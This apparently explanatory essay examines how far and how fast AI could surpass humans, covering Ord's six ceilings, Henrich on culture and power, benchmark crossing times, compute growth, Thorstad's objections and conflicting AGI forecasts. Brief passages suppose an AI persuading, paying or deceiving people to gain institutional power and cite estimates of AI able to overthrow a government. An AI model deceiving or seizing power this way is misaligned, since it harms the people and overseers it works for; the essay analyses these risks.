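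This is a good argument that people have not reached the limit, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is. How well a mind thinks must depend on more than the number of causes it can consider. In October 2025, superforecasters still beat the best language models on ForecastBench, even though the models could consider far more than three causes.

### Six ceilings

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists six ceilings at which AI might stop improving:

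| Ceiling | Why progress might stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict everything |
| Resources | The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars |
| Type of hardware | The best silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows |
| Type of algorithm | The best neural network may waste much of its computing power |
| Training data | Nobody has recorded some of what a system would need to learn |
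| The first AI's own flaws | It may be unable to keep improving its successors |

Only the first ceiling applies to every mind. The second applies to any mind with a fixed amount of matter and energy. Travelling to other stars would raise it, but much more slowly than the growth AI developers are used to. Ships spreading out at a constant speed would reach twice as far in twice the time, which would give access to about eight times as many stars.

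A better design or better data could overcome the other four limits. Our brains are limited by their hardware, because cells can't make silicon chips. AI could be limited in a similar way, perhaps even below the human level, but this would not show that stronger minds are impossible.

Runaway improvement in AI might stop well before the first ceiling. An AI could be far more capable than any human and still have the limitations of a neural network running on silicon. Ord warns that people who write about runaway improvement sometimes assume it would continue to that ceiling, and so imagine a perfectly rational or all-knowing machine.

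### Does more intelligence bring more power?

The result of a contest depends on what each side starts with and on how well it thinks. A perfect chess player with only a king can't beat a beginner who has a king and a queen.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that human power depends mostly on knowledge accumulated over many generations, and much less on individual cleverness. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian desert in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived well there, partly on flour made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers also made the flour but left out some of the steps that make it safe to eat. They grew weaker although they had plenty of it, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

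Henrich also describes tests in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees at judging quantities and understanding how objects behave, but far better at learning by watching others. (Adults would do better than toddlers at all of this, though they have also had more time to learn from other people.)

If Henrich is right, a brilliant mind on its own might achieve very little. Von Neumann could not have helped design computers if he had been born 10,000 years earlier. He needed universities, engineers and a government that would pay for the machines. By the same argument, an AI much cleverer than any person might not be much more powerful than a large company or government, which can draw on the knowledge and work of thousands of people.

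AI inherits our culture too. Developers train language models on a large part of everything people have written, so a new model starts with more of our accumulated knowledge than any one person could learn. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the culture of superintelligent machines would eventually develop much faster than ours, because machines can share their experience directly.

Henrich's argument can even make stronger minds seem more dangerous. The European armies that conquered much of Africa in the late nineteenth century had machine guns, steamships and quinine, but no better brains than the people they defeated. If accumulated knowledge gives one group so much power over another, a group of machines could become very powerful by accumulating it faster than people do, even if no single machine was much cleverer than a person.

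Intelligence also affects how much an individual gains from a culture. A chimpanzee can't learn from the books in a library, and people who grow up with the same schools and libraries still differ widely in what they achieve.

We can't easily say whether power would grow in proportion to intelligence, because intelligence has no agreed unit. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 to odds of 100 to 1. The same improvement looks steady in rating points and exponential in odds. So we can't say in general whether the returns to intelligence increase or diminish, but we can ask what a particular advantage would allow a mind to do.

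Some of what makes people powerful isn't in any text. A surgeon's skill is partly in the hands, and much of what a good manager knows about colleagues never gets written down. The power people get from institutions is even harder to acquire by reading. An AI can read every medical textbook, but it can't run a drug trial unless patients volunteer, a hospital takes part and a regulator approves. It could try to persuade, pay or deceive them, and a stronger mind would probably be better at all three. People could also give it control of the hospital because it runs hospitals well.

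## How fast would AI pass through the human range?

Minds far stronger than ours could be possible and still take decades to build. People who expect AI to overtake us suddenly usually also believe that once a machine is as capable as a rather dull person, it will soon be as capable as the cleverest.

### The village idiot and Einstein

This belief owes a lot to a drawing that Yudkowsky used in lectures and described in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. He wrote that in everyday life we picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. His own line starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, has the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side a little further along, and continues far beyond them. He placed the two humans so close together because he thought their brains have the same parts and differ at most by a few "engine tweaks", while a chimpanzee's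 brain differs much more in design.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky had reserved that part of the line for things like planet-sized computers, an idea he had come across at age twelve. He conceded that science fiction isn't evidence. His better argument was that brains did not evolve to do science, as shown by how hard it is to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

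According to AI Impacts, some people infer from the picture that once engineers can build an AI that matches the village idiot, they should need little extra effort to match Einstein, so AI would pass through the human range almost at once. Grace answered this reasoning with the rocket cars, which look alike although one of them still needs centuries of engineering.

The drawing also combines two independent claims, that there is a lot of room above Einstein and that the village idiot is close to him. If we could score minds, and the village idiot got 100 and Einstein 110, the best possible mind might score a million, or it might score 111. If Einstein scored 10,000 instead, the best possible mind could still score a million, or only 10,001. So we can't tell from the length of the line beyond Einstein how long a machine would take to reach him. Hofstadter's objection could mean that people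 differ more than Yudkowsky thought, or that there is less room above them.

Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that we have no unit of AI ability that always stands for the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of warming. Two people can therefore place the same minds at quite different distances apart on a scale of intelligence without disagreeing about any fact, so measuring those distances can't settle how fast AI would pass through the human range.

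### Forty years in chess

We can at least measure time. AI Impacts looked at how long machines took to climb through the human range in several games:

| Game | Starting level | Level reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rating of 1300 | Rating of 2800, about world champion | About 40 years |
| Draughts | Respectable amateur (1952) | Beat the second-highest rated player ever (1994) | About 40 years |
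| Go | Beginner | Most of the way to the best professionals | About 25 years |
| *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz | Lower champion level | Better than the best champion (2011) | 2 to 3 years |

The quiz program started near the top of the range. AI Impacts guesses that the whole climb would have taken at least a decade.

Machines took about as long to cross the human range in draughts as in chess, although chess has plenty of room above the best people and draughts has almost none. So having more room above the human range doesn't necessarily make the crossing quicker. Chess programs also didn't improve faster once they had passed the best people. They gained roughly 38 rating points a year on the way to 2800. Since 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the best programs have risen from about 2800 to about 3650, or 29 points a year.

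The figures for Go come from a 2013 study. By 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo had reached the top of the human range, after learning from millions of examples which moves were good. Progress that has been slow for decades can speed up when somebody finds a better method.

### Two years in mathematics

AI Impacts warns that most of its cases are board games, and that general intelligence may behave differently. A chess champion differs from a beginner partly because of twenty years of study. If we compared people with the same training, the range might be much narrower. Funding also differs, since a handful of enthusiasts wrote many of the early chess programs, while companies now spend billions of dollars on a single family of models.

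General models also improve in a different way. A better chess program is no better at draughts, but a better language model usually improves at many tasks together. On some tests, such models went from weak to expert in a couple of years:

| Test | Weak result | Expert result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces (programming contests) | GPT-4, March 2023: rating of 392 | o3, December 2024: rating of 2727 | 21 months |
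| GPQA (science questions) | GPT-4, released March 2023: 39 percent | o1, September 2024: better than experts with doctorates | 18 months |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4o, May 2024: 12 percent on an American school exam | Two companies' models, July 2025: gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 14 months |

A Codeforces rating of 392 is below those of nearly all contestants, and 2727 is well within the site's grandmaster range. On GPQA, skilled people from other fields scored only 34 percent even with internet access. The models then kept improving in mathematics. In May 2026, two years after GPT-4o got most of the school exam wrong, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart.

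These crossings are much faster than the ones in games, but the comparison overstates the general models' speed. Researchers tend to write a new test when models have just become good enough to attempt it, so the crossing times leave out the decades that AI took to reach the bottom of the range. All three tests also have answers that a computer can check, which lets developers give their models almost unlimited practice.

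Other abilities are still well behind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a November 2026 podcast, Patel said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics but can't be his video editor. On the Remote Labor Index, AI agents have not yet matched freelancers on most projects. There may therefore never be a single date on which AI passes from village idiot to Einstein, because it could be past Einstein at some tasks while still below the village idiot at others.

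### Tenfold a year

How fast AI crosses the rest of the range depends partly on how fast its resources grow. Genewein and colleagues combine three trends of the past decade. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms do the work of about 3 times as much hardware. Multiplying them gives the growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms:

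$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

They round this down to tenfold a year. If that rate continued for ten years, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold. For each copy of an AI model running today, that would be enough to run more copies than there are people on Earth. Each factor is uncertain, and some estimates put the gain from algorithms at sixfold a year, which would raise the total to 22.5-fold a year.

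Because the factors multiply, we can compare them by their logarithms. If algorithms improve threefold, they account for about 45 percent of the growth, spending for 38 percent and cheaper hardware for 17 percent. If they improve sixfold, they account for 58 percent.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms an even larger role. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), he wrote that they have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do, although computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for research. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a similar statement from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some of the most capable models of their time. Outsiders had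 generally assumed that it used more.

Kaplan's data show how much can change without a better basic model. Developers first train a model to predict text, and measure its errors with a number called the loss. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the loss and a score on a general index of ability for several models:

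| Model | Loss after the first stage (lower is better) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored lower than o1. Most of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 must have come after the first stage. But not all of that gain counts as better algorithms, because reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing.

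These gains show up in the overall pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after spring 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration came at about the time developers turned to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

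None of this establishes how much effective compute it takes to cross the human range. If going from an ordinary person to the best expert takes a thousand times as much, tenfold growth a year would provide it in three years. If it takes a million times as much, that would take six years. By this estimate, effective compute grew about 56-fold in the 21 months that general models took to cross the range on Codeforces. Chess programs took forty years, during which a dollar's worth of hardware became roughly 11 million times as powerful, if it improved 1.5-fold a year. So the range looks narrower for general models even after we allow for faster growth. But o3's training included programming problems, and the 56-fold figure may reflect the success of one training method more than the distance between people.

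### Could progress feed on itself?

Many forecasts of a sudden crossing rely on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against a strong version of this idea. He defines the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Its defenders usually assume that growth keeps speeding up. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher before 18 months have passed, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

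Thorstad argues that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence, that nobody has provided it, and that several things would slow the growth down. He doesn't claim that the growth is physically impossible.

One problem is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so companies needed far more people and money to keep up that pace. Thorstad adds that ideas would get harder to find no matter who did the research, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem.

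The usual reply is that AI could also increase the number of researchers. Suppose that AIs do all the research, that each doubling of their efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them, and that the first doubling takes four months. What happens next depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last:

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time taken by the first four doublings |
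|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 4, 3, 2.3 and 1.7 months |
| 2 times as much | 4, 4, 4 and 4 months |
| 3 times as much | 4, 6, 9 and 13.5 months |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but in the top row progress still speeds up because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's own example, computer chips, belongs near that row. Difficulty rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more work than the last. His evidence therefore shows that research gets harder, but not that it gets harder fast enough to prevent acceleration. Nobody knows whether AI algorithms follow the same pattern as chips, or for how long.

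Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Amdahl's law applies to AI research too, so any part that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. AI companies need factories, power stations and chips, which take time to build however clever the program is.

The most important bottleneck may be the computing power needed for experiments. A researcher with a hundred ideas and enough chips to test one is not much better off than a researcher with one idea. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

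$$\text{progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{computing for experiments})^{0.45}$$

In this model, ten times as much labour with the same number of chips would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a thousand times as much would make it about 45 times as fast. More labour always speeds up research, even if the number of chips is fixed, whereas under Amdahl's law extra labour eventually stops helping. The exponents are guesses, and nobody has tested the formula with anything like a thousand times the labour.

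Some improvements also help mainly at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. AIs that could run only small experiments might discard it. Davidson thinks this counts only slightly against an explosion driven by software alone, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of their training runs changes little in that time.

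Patel is more optimistic about automated research because machines can check much of it. An AI can try a change and see whether the loss falls. He also paid for a study of public models and training data from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of those data improvements came from filtering text or generating it artificially, which needs no expertise outside machine learning. But Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 shows that a lower loss doesn't always mean a more capable model. An AI that tried only to lower the loss could miss the most valuable improvements.

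Thorstad also argues that ability grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in performance. This is a good reason not to expect a machine with a million times the hardware to be a million times as clever. But steady gains would still take AI through the human range if computing power kept growing tenfold a year.

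He challenged defenders of the hypothesis to name a measure that rises exponentially. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since produced one. It estimates how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that a model can complete half the time. This was about five minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Lewis's point about units applies here too, since we can't say whether going from one hour to two is as big an improvement as going from ten hours to twenty.

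Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. He argues against predictions of growth by many orders of magnitude. AI might need much less growth than that to get from the level of an average professional to that of the best in the world, so his objections are stronger against AI rapidly moving far beyond us than against AI overtaking us.

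### Is research already speeding up?

If AI accelerates its own progress, the first signs should appear inside the companies that build it. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, estimates that AI had made engineers about 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research, which also needs chips.

Later evidence suggests a larger effect. According to Tadepalli, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI itself caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli puts the share due to AI below half. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has a good reason to buy more chips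 for their experiments, and some of the resulting progress is due to the chips.

The blogger nostalgebraist is more sceptical, pointing out in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. Both companies may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic about a year behind. If so, Anthropic's speed-up is not the start of a runaway process, and the two doublings give us no reason to expect another.

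### Forecasts that disagree

Several leading researchers expect AGI soon, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, by which he means human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities. His proposed test is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein did. On 25 November 2026 his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI means matching a typical person at most mental tasks, a much lower standard than matching Einstein. Legg's forecast doesn't cover how long AI would then take to overtake the best people.

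Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree about that later stage. Patel (2026) interviewed them together in November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies will probably automate all their own research in 2027.

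Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether software could improve enormously while the supply of chips and real-world data stayed about the same. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to expect ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo expects faster research to remove many of AI's present weaknesses, such as its need for so much data.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, also takes a rapid explosion seriously. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a 1 in 3 chance that AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year unless companies slow down. The technology writer Ramez Naam, however, argued in September that no explosion is imminent, according to Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

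People who expected fast AI progress have recently been more accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they forecast for the next six months tended to happen within six to eighteen months. This is a reason to take short-term forecasts seriously, but it doesn't test predictions of an intelligence explosion, because nobody has yet fully automated AI research.

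Hardly any of these disputes concern the ceiling on intelligence. Erdil and Kokotajlo both discuss a future in which AIs far exceed people in numbers and ability, but they differ over how soon it will come. Thorstad's objections are also mostly about speed, although he expects physical limits to slow growth eventually. Some of Ord's ceilings come from today's chips and algorithms, and these could delay AI for years without limiting later designs.

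People do disagree about the ceiling for particular kinds of work. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, suggested that open-ended problems might become so much harder at each level that talented people are already near the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view of political forecasting. *Intermediate Superintelligence* also predicted that AI would take years, perhaps decades, to move well beyond us, partly because researchers must wait for training runs to finish. That wait would slow progress even if there were no ceiling. If companies fully automate their research in 2027 and progress barely accelerates, Erdil will have been right about the speed, but machines might still end up as far above people as Kokotajlo expects.
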